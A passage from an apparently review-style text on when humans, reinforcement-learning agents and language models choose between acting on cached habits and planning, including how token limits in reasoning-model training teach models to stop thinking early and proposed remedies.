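The notice may also arrive when the person is too occupied to plan. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Otto and colleagues in which people sometimes had to remember two numbers while playing the older spaceship game. On those trials they showed almost no planning. A driver deep in conversation might likewise remember the closure only at the barrier, though the cause would be more a temporary lack of capacity than a learned judgement that planning is useless.

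Habit can also help a learner start planning again. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who habitually checks the traffic report before leaving work. This person checks without first deciding whether to plan, and the report provides the information that makes planning worthwhile.

### Silent, rare and costly changes

The tunnel is the clearest case of a silent change, because the old action brings exactly the same reward as before. A learner can discover the change only by being told about it or by planning with up-to-date information, whereas it would discover a closed bridge on the first morning. Learners that rely on surprise should therefore be quicker to leave an option that has become worse than to find one that has become better.

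For rare changes, the question is how often to check. Suppose a learner relies entirely on occasional planning, with the values and learning rate used above. Each check loses an average of 0.8 points while the environment is stable, but frequent checks shorten the delay after a change. If the learner plans on a share e of trials and the environment stays stable for T trials before it changes, the total loss is about

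0.8eT + 7/e − 7

The first term is the loss from checking. The rest is the 1.4 points lost on each trial where the learner doesn't plan, until it has planned five times. The total is smallest when e = √(8.75/T).

| Stable trials before a change | Best share of trials to plan on | Trials until planning resumes | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 53 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 3.0% | 169 | 230 |
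| 100,000 | 0.9% | 535 | 741 |

When changes are a hundred times rarer, the best learner takes ten times as long to respond to one. It still plans too little after the change by the definition used here, but no other rate of checking would have done better on average. A long delay after a rare change is therefore weak evidence that the learner's policy is bad.

Occasional checks give little protection when a single mistake causes a large loss. Suppose the first wrong action after a change loses 1,000 points. A learner that plans on 5% of trials has only a 5% chance of planning before it takes that action, and uncertainty and prediction errors would signal the change only afterwards. Planning on every trial would prevent the loss if the learner's model were up to date, but planning uses 0.8 points a trial, so this is worthwhile only if such a change happens more often than once in 1,250 trials.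 If a cue marked the dangerous trials, the learner could plan only on those.

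## Artificial agents that choose between reacting and planning

Engineers who build an agent can find out when its cached action is wrong, set how long planning takes, and force the agent to plan to see whether it does better, whereas psychologists have to infer such things. In an early example, *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017), Hamrick and colleagues trained a controller to decide how often to consult an internal model before acting. Labiosa and Hanna count this among methods that treat reacting and planning as equally quick. In their own agent, planning takes time the agent could have spent moving.

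### A reactive ensemble and a planner

Labiosa and Hanna's agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible in each of five environments. It pushes boxes onto targets (Box Push), fetches a key to unlock a door (DoorKey), steers a robot arm around obstacles (Fetch), finds its way through a maze (Maze) and crosses an open space with objects in the way (Navigation). Each environment has 20 tasks with different layouts.

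The reactive policy is an *ensemble* of four neural networks that learned to copy a planner's moves on ten of the 20 tasks. Where movement is continuous, the agent averages the networks' four proposals and measures its uncertainty by how much they vary. Where it has a fixed set of actions, it averages the probabilities that the networks give to each action j and calculates the entropy of the result:

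u(s) = −Σ P(j) log P(j)

This is zero when the ensemble is sure of one action and highest when all actions look equally good.

The planner is A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes, and it works from an accurate model of the environment. It can make a short, medium or long plan, which in most of the environments means 5, 10 or 15 steps. The total reward for a plan of k steps is

−αk − k

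The first term is the time spent planning and the second is the time spent carrying out the plan. A reactive step gets a reward of −1. With the usual setting of α = 0.5, a 10-step plan takes 15 units of time, so it is worthwhile only if the reactive policy would need more than 15 steps to get as far. The agent carries out each plan to the end without checking whether the plan is working.

The metacontrol policy receives the ensemble's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its last choice, along with the same information from its three previous decisions. It does not observe the environment directly. Labiosa and Hanna trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method that keeps each update small.

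The researchers compared the agent with versions that always reacted or always made plans of a fixed length. They also retrained it without some of its information. Each score is the negative of the average total time per task, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Environment | Learned choice | Best fixed strategy | Always reacting | Learned choice without uncertainty | Learned choice without history |
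|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −44.7 | −133.0 | −73.9 | −110.7 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −27.2 | −135.2 | −27.9 | −26.1 |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −30.0 | −132.4 | −16.1 | −21.1 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −24.5 | −56.2 | −25.0 | −19.1 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −41.2 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −40.7 |

Being able to choose helped in every environment. It cut the total time by 59% in Fetch and 46% in Box Push, but by only 4% in Navigation, where always making short plans was nearly as good. In Fetch, the agent reacted on 77% of its decisions, even though an agent that always reacted took more than ten times as long. The reactive policy was evidently good enough most of the time, and the agent needed only a few plans to handle the other cases.

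Labiosa and Hanna also trained agents under other conditions. The metacontrol policy learned never to plan when the reactive policy had practised on every task, and it planned less when planning took longer. Adding a little random noise to the agent's movements raised the share of reactive choices from about 45% to 70%, mainly because the agent stopped choosing long plans, which it could not correct along the way. Similarly, people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues relied more on cached values when they could not predict where their choices would lead.

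In all these cases, the researchers tested the agent in the same conditions they trained it in. They did not train an agent where planning was slow and then make planning fast. The metacontrol policy receives no input about how long planning takes, so after such a change it would probably keep reacting too often until further training corrected it. The commuter whose talkative child has left home has the same problem, but she can notice that the car is quiet.

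### What disagreement can reveal

The uncertainty score accounts for most of the benefit of choosing between reacting and planning. Without it, the agent did no better than the best fixed strategy in four of the five environments. Labiosa and Hanna describe the losses from removing the score in DoorKey, Maze and Navigation as small, and suggest that the agent could partly replace the score with its record of distances. But the benefit of choosing was also small in those three environments, and removing the score eliminated it.

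In Box Push, the agent without the score did much worse than one that always made medium plans. A single wrong push can trap a box in a corner for good, so an agent that reacts at the wrong moment can't recover. Removing the history hurt performance even more, perhaps because the agent could no longer detect whether it was making progress. Removing the distance to the goal, however, improved the Box Push score to −20.9.

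Uncertainty is a useful signal because the four networks learned from the same examples. They tend to agree in situations like those examples, but nothing in their training makes them agree elsewhere. Suppose four such networks have learned the commuter's drive. At the junction near her home, each gives the bridge a probability of 97%, and the entropy is 0.13. At a junction in a strange town, two networks give the left turn 97% and two give it 3%. The average is 50%, and the entropy rises to 0.69. (It would also be 0.69 if all four networks gave each turn 50%, so for fixed actions the score measures indecision as well as disagreement.)

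Suppose the commuter's firm moves to the other side of town, and the networks receive only a picture of the junction. The picture is the same as before, so each network still gives the bridge 97% and the entropy is still 0.13. In the formula, uncertainty depends only on the networks' input. More networks would not help, because they would all have learned the same outdated answer. If the picture also showed the new office, the networks' predictions might differ, but only because the picture was unfamiliar.

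The distance to the goal could provide a second warning. If the agent measures the distance to the new office, it will no longer shrink as expected, and the history will show this after a few moves. Labiosa and Hanna saw something similar in Navigation, where the agent appeared to detect when the reactive policy was stuck against an object and switched to planning. But this warning comes only after some wrong moves, which could be too late in Box Push. If the agent still measures the distance to the old office, it won't get this warning.

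Labiosa and Hanna did not test a hidden change of goal. Their agent might not respond well even to the second warning, because it may rarely have encountered cases where the networks were confident but made no progress.

### Unfamiliar to the networks but not to the metacontrol policy

Labiosa and Hanna call ten of the 20 tasks in each environment "out-of-distribution", but the label applies only to the reactive policy, which had not practised on them. The metacontrol policy trained on a mixture of both kinds of task, so it could learn by trial and error that planning was worthwhile in the unfamiliar ones.

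Labiosa and Hanna report no test, in the main text or the appendix, on tasks that were new to the metacontrol policy. They included five pairs of starts and goals in each Maze layout to see whether the policy generalised across goals, but they give no separate results for pairs it had not trained on. The results therefore show that an agent can learn when not to rely on its reactive policy in a known set of tasks, but not that this ability carries over to new ones.

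With so few tasks, the metacontrol policy may also have learned to recognise some of them. Outside Maze, each task has a single start and goal, so the policy could use the starting distance to identify a task where planning helps. That cue would no longer be reliable in a new layout. The uncertainty score is more likely to transfer, since high uncertainty should mean much the same thing in any layout, but only a test on new tasks could confirm this.

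An experimenter could directly test for too little planning using the agents that learned never to plan because their reactive policy had practised on every task. The experimenter would give them unfamiliar tasks and compare agents forced to plan with agents left to choose. The uncertainty score would probably rise, but the agents left to choose would have had little reason to learn to plan when uncertainty is high.

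### An agent that trains itself out of planning

In three of the environments, Labiosa and Hanna let the reactive policy keep learning. Whenever the agent planned, they saved the planner's moves, and at regular intervals they trained the four networks to copy them. Over about a million steps, the ensemble's uncertainty fell, and the agent ended up reacting every time.

The agent formed a good habit in the right way. It planned where its networks were uncertain, trained them on the resulting plans, and stopped planning once they no longer required it. It still planned enough, because the tasks stayed the same and more planning would have wasted time.

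The same process could make a later change harder to handle. The networks learn only from the planner's moves, so they get no new examples once the agent stops planning. If the goal then moves without changing the networks' inputs, their uncertainty stays low, so the agent doesn't plan and the networks aren't corrected. The metacontrol policy also no longer trains on cases of high uncertainty, so it could gradually lose the ability to respond to them if its training continued.

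Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether their agent could detect when its reactive policy gets worse. The policy might get worse if the networks are too small to store good actions for every situation, or if new learning overwrites old. If the four networks forget in different ways, they would begin to disagree, so the uncertainty score might detect the decline. The score is less likely to detect a change in the environment, which can make the networks' outputs wrong without changing them.

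Labiosa and Hanna's planner also had a perfect model of the environment throughout. If the environment changed and the model became outdated, the agent could respond to high uncertainty by switching to a planner that does no better than the networks. They describe learned models as a natural next step.

### A network that learns when to simulate

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) provide better evidence from tests in new surroundings in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to navigate mazes with 16 squares. Each episode lasted 20 simulated seconds and had a new layout and a hidden goal. When the agent reached the goal, it earned a reward and was moved to a random square, from which it had to find its way back.

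The agent could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route of up to eight steps, which took 120 milliseconds. Imagining a route was therefore worthwhile if it saved more than 0.3 moves on average. The agent drew the imagined moves from its own learned policy and predicted their results with a learned model. It became more likely to take the route's first step if the route reached the goal, and less likely if it did not. Planning therefore adjusted the stored policy immediately instead of replacing it with a separate planner's answer.

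After training, the agent imagined routes on about 30% of its decisions. It earned less when Jensen and colleagues stopped it from imagining routes, and also when they kept the number of imagined routes the same but shuffled their timing. The effect of shuffling shows that the agent had learned when planning was useful as well as how often.

The agent's timing partly matched that of 94 people who played the same game. People thought longer when the agent was more likely to imagine a route, with a correlation of 0.19. The correlation fell to 0.07 after accounting for distance to the goal, which by itself predicted thinking time better than the agent's likelihood of imagining a route did (0.27). Much of the match therefore reflects a tendency to think longer when the goal is far away.

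Jensen and colleagues trained each agent on 8 million episodes, which covered only about 3% of the roughly 270 million possible combinations of layout and goal, so nearly all the test mazes were new. The researchers kept the network's weights fixed during testing, so it had to adapt using only the information it carried from step to step, but it still found near-optimal routes.

The agent's metacontrol policy therefore worked in mazes it had never seen, which goes beyond what Labiosa and Hanna tested. However, the new mazes came from the same generator as the old ones, and the agent could see the walls. It also started each episode with its short-term memory wiped, so it had no earlier route to unlearn. Adding a wall halfway through an episode, after the agent had used the same path several times, would be a closer parallel to the commuter's closed bridge.

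As in joint training, the agent planned less often as it gained experience. Smaller networks also often planned more than larger ones. Jensen and colleagues suggest that planning makes up for limited experience and capacity, since a large enough network with enough training could in principle react perfectly without it. Such an agent should plan less as it improves, so a decline in planning does not by itself indicate a problem.

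### Language models that decide when to replan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) gave a similar choice to language models playing Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. At each step, the model could either name an action or write a new plan first. A plan stayed in view until the model replaced it, so part of the cache was written text. The game paused while the model wrote, so planning used tokens but no game time.

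The researchers began with a 70-billion-parameter model that had no special training for the game. They told it to plan at fixed intervals, because it usually planned either always or never when asked to plan only when necessary. They then trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model to decide for itself when to plan. Some versions first learned from 1,024 example games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. All the versions of the smaller model shown below then practised the game through reinforcement learning.

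| Model | When it planned | Reward | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, no training for the game | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70 billion, no training for the game | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70 billion, no training for the game | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion, practice only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8 billion, practice only | When it chose | 0.210 | 10,819 |
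| 8 billion, examples then practice | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8 billion, examples then practice | When it chose | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and earned less. Paglieri and colleagues think constant replanning makes a model keep switching plans. In a second game, where models searched for a target in a network of points, the model that planned at every step backtracked most often. Replanning can therefore hurt performance even when thinking takes no game time.

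Practice alone did not teach the smaller model to plan well. When it could choose whether to plan, it wrote about 20 times as many tokens as the version that never planned and earned less reward. Too much planning or poor plans could explain this result, and these figures don't show which. After learning from examples, the model that chose when to plan earned the most reward with about a sixth of the tokens.

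With more practice, the models planned less often and wrote shorter plans while their scores improved. When the researchers deducted reward for each planning token, planning fell further but the scores barely changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the models had absorbed much of the necessary reasoning into their weights, as Labiosa and Hanna's networks did when they copied the planner. If so, the reduced planning was enough for Crafter, but it might not be enough if the game's rules changed.

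Other training settings reduced planning too much. Early attempts to penalise frequent planning, long answers and invalid actions often produced models that never planned. In another set of runs, which varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model, models trained with a weak penalty tended to plan once at the beginning of a game and then stop. A learned rule for when to plan may therefore depend on details of training that have little to do with how useful planning is.

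Some evidence suggests that the models replanned for good reasons. Another language model judged 41% of the trained model's replanning to be a justified response to events such as the arrival of a monster, compared with 35% before reinforcement learning. The trained model completed a further 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16%. It neither finished the remaining plans, about two-fifths of the total, nor had a clear reason to drop them. These judgements concern visible surprises, so they provide little evidence about plans that went out of date without any visible sign.

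The quality of its plans also limited the trained model. With plans written by a person, it eventually collected a diamond and completed the game, which it never did alone. Planning more often would not have been enough if the model could not write such plans itself.

Paglieri and colleagues tested the trained models only in Crafter, with the same rules and goals as in training, though each game had a new map that the models had not seen. In other games they tested only models without this training, so it is unknown whether a model that learned to plan sparingly in Crafter would plan more in a less familiar game.

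### Training across many possible environments

One possible remedy is to vary the environment during training. An agent trained in a single stable environment gains nothing by learning to check whether its cache still works. Training in many environments could make checking useful, provided the agent can tell them apart or find out which kind it is in.

Take the earlier figures, where planning gains 1.4 points per trial if the cache has become unreliable and loses 0.8 if it has not. Suppose the agent practises in environments that each last 100 trials, and the cache is unreliable in one in ten. An agent that stores a single average for planning gets

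0.1 × 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.58

and never plans, in spite of the varied training.

A more flexible agent could plan on the first three trials of each environment, then keep planning only if at least two of those plans corrected the cache. In an unreliable environment, where the cache is wrong on 60% of trials, the agent keeps planning 65% of the time and gains about 92 points on average over the 100 trials. In a reliable one, where the cache is wrong on 5% of trials, it keeps planning less than 1% of the time and loses about 3 points on average. Across the mixture, the rule earns an average of 6.6 points more per environment than never planning. If every training environment were reliable, the rule would only lose points, and training would eliminate it.

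This agent would miss a change on trial 50 because it checks only at the start. Later checks would be worthwhile only if training included changes partway through a run of trials. Jensen and colleagues' agent has a similar limitation, since it was trained on new mazes but not on mazes that changed while it was using them.

Varied training can also protect against a faulty description of the environment, as Kemtur and colleagues found in their route-planning game. Mehta and colleagues (2022) develop the same approach in *Leveraging machine learning to automatically derive robust decision strategies from imperfect models*, because even experts cannot describe real decisions completely and accurately. If an expert estimates the risk that house prices will fall, for example, the method also includes worlds where the risk is higher or lower, and searches for a strategy that works well across them.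 People who were taught such strategies for route planning and for choosing between risky options made better decisions in both cases than people who had learned no strategy.

That result supports training for uncertainty about the world, but it does not directly address stale caches. The strategies specify what people should look at before they decide, whereas a metacontrol policy must also determine whether to look at all. The strategies also protect only against possibilities that the designer included. For example, a method that considers different risks of falling house prices will not necessarily work if a new tax on selling is introduced.

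Preparing for change can also lower performance while the environment stays the same. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, simulated a planner that could remember only some of the connections in its environment. When its memory was very limited, remembering the general layout worked better just after the rewards moved, but remembering mainly the routes to the current reward worked better while the rewards stayed in place.

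## How a training limit on thinking becomes a habit in language models

The models that played Crafter chose whether to write a plan before acting. *Reasoning models*, language models that write out their working before they answer, usually choose when to stop thinking, and training shapes that choice. Some can skip thinking altogether, but many think about every problem. Deciding when to stop is a metacontrol decision even on a maths problem, although solving one is not planning in the strict sense because no action's consequences are at stake.

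### Why an unfinished answer earns nothing

Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares the attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

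Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Training on long attempts takes a lot of computation, because each new token depends on everything the model has already written, so the work grows with roughly the square of the length. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a small model on answers averaging around 95,000 tokens would take one H100 chip 27 months. Developers therefore set a token limit. An attempt cut off at the limit has no final answer to check, so it earns a reward of 0, even if the model was one line away from the solution.

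Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times, finishes correctly twice and runs out of tokens six times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two finished attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. *Cliff* (2026) derives the general rule that GRPO pushes towards longer answers only when the correct ones are longer on average than the wrong ones. Unfinished answers count as wrong and have the maximum length, so when many attempts hit the limit, GRPO pushes towards shorter answers.

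### What happens when the limit rises

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured how such a model behaves when it later gets a larger thinking budget. They trained three small open models on competition maths, with token limits so tight that the untrained models usually ran out on the test problems. They then tested each model on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using both its training limit and much larger budgets. The table shows averages over three training runs. "Base" is the model before this training, and 4k means about 4,000 tokens. The largest budget was 64k for Qwen and 16k for the other two.

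| Model | Training limit | Accuracy at that limit, base → trained | Accuracy at the largest budget, base → trained | Mean tokens at the largest budget, base → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4k | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.2% | 27.32k → 4.97k |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8k | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27.32k → 6.22k |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1k | 0.0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6.85k → 1.05k |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2k | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6.85k → 1.90k |
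| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1k | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6.11k → 1.01k |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2k | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6.11k → 1.97k |

Qwen trained with the 4k limit beat its base model by 34.8 points at 4k but trailed it by 30.2 points at 64k. It was still ahead at 16k, by 47.6% to 38.9%, but had fallen behind by 32k, where it scored 48.2% to the base model's 65.6%. A developer who tested it only near its training limit would see a large improvement and miss the loss. All 18 training runs showed the same reversal.

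Zavidnyi and colleagues call this *budget internalization*. When allowed far more tokens, the trained models stay near their old limit and their accuracy stops rising. The learned limit is approximate. The 4k model still ran past 4k tokens on 22% of its AIME attempts, while the 8k model averaged well under 8k. The whole range of answer lengths had shifted down, but the experiment can't show whether the model represents the limit or has learned to favour the shorter reasoning that earned rewards.

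The effect also appeared when the researchers trained on 104 kinds of computer-generated puzzle instead of competition maths. Qwen went from 31.1 points ahead on AIME at 4k to 25.0 behind at 64k. Nemotron gained only 0.6 points at its training limit and still ended up 10.6 points behind.

### Which part of training causes it

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues retrained Qwen with the 8k limit and changed one part of the training at a time. They also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to copy example answers. Each figure below is the difference from the base model's AIME score, in percentage points.

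| Training | At 8k | At 64k |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems | +34.2 | −24.2 |
| Ignore unfinished answers | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty for very long answers | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Make the model answer at the limit | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Remove the weighting by answer length | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Weak pull towards the base model | +37.9 | −22.5 |
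| Strong pull towards the base model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Copy answers that ended naturally within 4k | −1.4 | +4.3 |
| Copy answers cut short at 4k | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Each result comes from a single training run, and each accuracy has a 95% interval of up to about 11 points either way, so only the large differences mean much.

Problem difficulty matters because the limit cuts off more answers on harder problems. The base model ran past 8k tokens on 24% of the easier problems, 79% of the standard ones and 99% of the harder ones. Training on the easier problems reduced performance at 64k tokens much less, but it also taught the model much less.

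Of the changes to GRPO, those to how training scores unfinished answers had the largest effect. Ignoring these answers removes the penalty for running over the limit, but most of the loss remained, probably because the answers that still earned rewards were short. In *EasyPPO* (2026), which used PPO, ignoring unfinished answers also let their share climb towards 100%, since nothing pushed the model to finish. With GRPO, making the model answer as soon as it reached the limit removed almost all of the loss at 64k, but also the whole gain at 8k. The test may account for part of that missing gain, because it gave no credit for unfinished answers and, unlike training, did not prompt the model to answer at the limit.

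The pull towards the base model is a penalty that grows as the trained model's token probabilities move away from the original ones. In the formula for what training maximises, it is the last term:

reward-based objective − β × KL(trained model, base model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty made almost no difference at β = 0.001, but at β = 0.01 it removed over half of the loss at 64k and reduced the gain at 8k from 41.3 points to 23.2.

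The supervised runs show that the habit does not depend on reinforcement learning. Both trained the model on its own correct answers, all about 4k tokens or shorter. In the first set, the reasoning had ended naturally. For the second, the researchers cut longer reasoning off at 4k tokens, made the model answer at once, and kept the correct answers. Only the second set taught the model to stop improving. Zavidnyi and colleagues attribute this to the cut rather than to shortness alone. But the second set probably also contained harder problems, because a model tends to finish early on problems it finds easy. Pairing harder problems with short reasoning would teach the model more directly to think too little.

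### When the shorter answer is good enough

The models also gave shorter answers to graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), but their scores fell much less than in maths. At 64k, Qwen with the 4k limit trailed its base model by 9.1 points on science and 9.0 on programming, while with the 8k limit it trailed by 2.2 and 1.0. Nemotron with the 2k limit beat its base model on science by 4.0 points.

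Training with the 8k limit cut Qwen's average answer from 11.15k to 4.56k tokens on science and from 38.32k to 8.31k on programming. The base model used about 86,000 extra tokens for each additional problem it got right on AIME, about 300,000 on science, and about 3 million on programming. The last two figures are rough because they divide by very small differences in accuracy. Whether the trained model thinks too little therefore depends on how many extra tokens a correct answer is worth. At many values, it would be right to stop early on programming problems and wrong to do so on AIME, but the model learned the same habit for both.

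Some of the gain at small budgets also comes from learning to stop thinking and answer, which has little to do with better reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted the base Qwen at 4k tokens, closed its reasoning and prompted it for an answer. Its science score rose from 4.0% to 60.3%, close to the 67.2% of the model trained at 4k. The base model had usually done enough thinking to answer but had not stopped. On AIME, the same interruption raised its score only from 0.6% to 9.4%, against 35.9% for the trained model. For those problems, training had taught the model to reach answers in fewer steps.

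### Making the trained model continue

If the trained model's only problem is that it stops too soon, making it continue should restore the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues took responses from the Qwen model trained with a 4k-token limit, deleted the final answer and the marker that ends the reasoning, added the word "Wait" and let the model continue. They did this up to four times per problem, with room for 64k tokens.

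Accuracy did not change on AIME, but it rose by 2.7 points on science and 5.0 on programming. The researchers conclude that training both compressed the model's reasoning and taught it when to stop.

Their result fits that conclusion but does not show that the model has lost the ability to reason at length. The four interruptions added only about 2,600 tokens per AIME problem, bringing the total to around 8,000, compared with the base model's 27,000. The model had also just reached an answer, and "Wait" gave it no new idea to pursue. In an example from the paper, it responds by checking a correct answer again.

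Continuing may also be unfamiliar to the model. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Cache* that a model writing past its training length has to build on text longer than any it saw in training, and that its reasoning then often becomes repetitive. To avoid this, their method has the model reason for up to 16k tokens, summarise what it found in a paragraph or two, discard the reasoning and start again from the problem and the summary.

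They applied this to a 4-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning under a 32k limit. Over 12 rounds, its score on HMMT, another mathematics competition, rose from 48.3% to 60.2%, so ordinary training had left it able to use more computation. But the model they started from almost never wrote more than 16k tokens, so a 32k limit would have cut off few of its answers, and it may never have picked up the habit. Restarting the models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under tight limits would be a fairer test of whether they can still reason at length.

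The forcing result matters because a learner plans too little only if it could do better by planning more. Longer reasoning can help the base Qwen model on AIME, but nobody has yet got the trained 4k model to benefit from it. The trained model's deficit probably comes partly from an outdated rule for when to stop, and may also come partly from a change in how it reasons once it starts. The problems stayed the same kind and only the allowance changed, so no stored answer became outdated. In this respect, the model is most like the commuter who can plan quickly again now that her talkative child has left home.

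### Evidence from other and larger models

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested models with at most about five billion active parameters, and say larger ones might behave differently. Earlier work on models of similar size partly supports their findings. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that several open reasoning models gained almost nothing on AIME when their token budget doubled from 16k to 32k, beyond what they had trained with. Aghajohari and colleagues saw the same plateau in 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with 8k and 24k limits.

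A low limit does not always have this effect. Setlur and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Although the model was trained with a limit of 1k tokens or less, it kept improving when given eight to sixteen times as many. In Countdown, checking an equation is much easier than finding one, so each further attempt has a real chance of success and the model can check the result. On multiplication, which the model was poor at checking, sixteen times the tokens raised accuracy by no more than 2%. A training limit seems to do less harm when longer reasoning visibly improves results within that limit.

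The best evidence of this pattern in large models comes from Moonshot AI, whose models have about a trillion parameters. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes "length-overfitting", in which models trained under rigid token budgets often fail to use extra tokens on complex problems and fall back on truncated reasoning. The report gives no figures for the size of the effect.

Other observations of large models are harder to interpret. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used a median of 420 thinking tokens per turn with a budget of 32k and 387 with a budget of 4k. The model may have had a habit of thinking briefly, or the turns may have needed little thought.

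AIME would no longer be much use for testing a model as large as Kimi K2.5, which scores 96.1% on the 2025 problems and so has little room to improve with extra thinking. A test at larger scale needs problems on which the base model still improves when given tens of thousands more tokens, and a training limit low enough to cut off many of its answers.

### Partial remedies

The obvious remedy is a higher limit, but that again requires more compute, and some developers want shorter answers. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise of 16k tokens for a robot-control model. Tighter limits noticeably hurt performance on complex tasks, while much looser ones weakened a reward for brevity.

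Moonshot AI's remedy, called Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token limit for that problem, which the developers set from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. They drop this limit for problems the model still often gets wrong. In the other phase, the model may write up to the maximum length. Long correct answers therefore keep earning rewards half the time, which should help the model stay able to write them. Toggle cut token use by 25–30% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

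Setlur and colleagues instead raise the limit and the difficulty of the problems together. At each stage they choose the smallest limit that lets the model finish most of its answers and still gain by reasoning further. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way, with limits up to 16k tokens, kept improving when allowed up to 32k. This fits the finding that cut-off answers cause the harm.

Restarting can extend the gains much further. Aghajohari and colleagues train a model to reason in 8k-token blocks, carrying only the last part of each block into the next, and it keeps improving beyond its total training budget, where ordinary models level off. Wu and colleagues trained a model to work from its own summaries, and its score on HMMT rose from 40% to nearly 70% as its budget increased from 16k to 512k tokens. Their method works around the habit more than it removes it, because each round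 still ends within the length the model trained on, and whoever runs the model decides how many rounds to allow.

A model's token budget could also be stated in its prompt. This alone did not work for Zavidnyi and colleagues, as the base Qwen averaged 23.4k tokens whether the prompt allowed 4k or 16k. They then trained a version whose prompt always stated the 4k limit. With the statement removed and 64k tokens available, it scored 52.2%, compared with 76.1% for the base model, so the habit persisted without the statement. This is unsurprising, because the stated limit never varied during training and so carried no information.

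Varying the budget during training could teach a model to adjust its thinking to the budget. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens that tell the model its budget, and its final stage of training mixes budgets from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. It was tested with budgets of up to 10,000, less than twice the largest training budget. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, feed the budget into the network directly and give larger budgets to problems the model often fails. They report accuracy gains of up to 8.3% under tight budgets and 34% fewer tokens than unconstrained reasoning. These are improvements in saving tokens, so they don't show whether the method prevents budget internalization, in which a model fails to use the tokens it has.

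## Whether language models think more when a problem is unfamiliar

Training with a token limit can teach a model to stop early. Even so, reasoning models write far more on some problems than on others, and researchers often take a long answer as a sign that the problem was hard for the model. If that were right, models should reason longer on unfamiliar problems, much as uncertainty about cached values prompts planning in the model of Keramati and colleagues.

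### Searching an empty grid

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this with mazes, where they could count how much work each problem takes. They used A*, the same algorithm that planned for Labiosa and Hanna's agent. A* keeps a list of squares it could examine next and picks the one with the fewest total steps, counting those taken so far and the estimated number left to the goal. They recorded a line each time A* added a square to the list or examined one, and used the length of this record to measure how hard the maze was.

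They then trained a small language model from scratch on the search records and solutions for 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid. All the mazes came from one generator, which never creates loops, so only one route joins any two open squares. The model learned to write a search record and then a route. On 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, it found a correct route 80% of the time, and its records were roughly as long as A*'s.

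The next test used 100 grids with no walls, and the model produced a valid route for only five of them. The length of its records was almost unrelated to the length of A*'s, and on some of the easiest grids it reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a valid route. Length also did not track difficulty on grids with randomly scattered walls, which can contain loops. Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of the reasoning depends on how close a problem is to the training data, and that its difficulty matters little.

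The unfamiliar problem therefore changed how much the model wrote, but not in a useful way, and the most striking error was writing too much. The model had only searched mazes without loops, so it probably could not search an open grid, and writing more tokens did not help. The 95 failures are thus not evidence that it planned too little. It had also learned by copying A*, with no reward for stopping at a good moment. A large model trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of problems has had more chance to learn when reasoning helps.

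The same group found another reason to be careful with token counts. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on mazes paired with search records from other mazes. These models solved about as many mazes as models trained on correct records, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of correct routes without making the written searches any more valid. If irrelevant reasoning can help as much as relevant reasoning, the length of the reasoning is a poor measure of how much a model planned. Comparing the same model's accuracy with and without thinking is safer.

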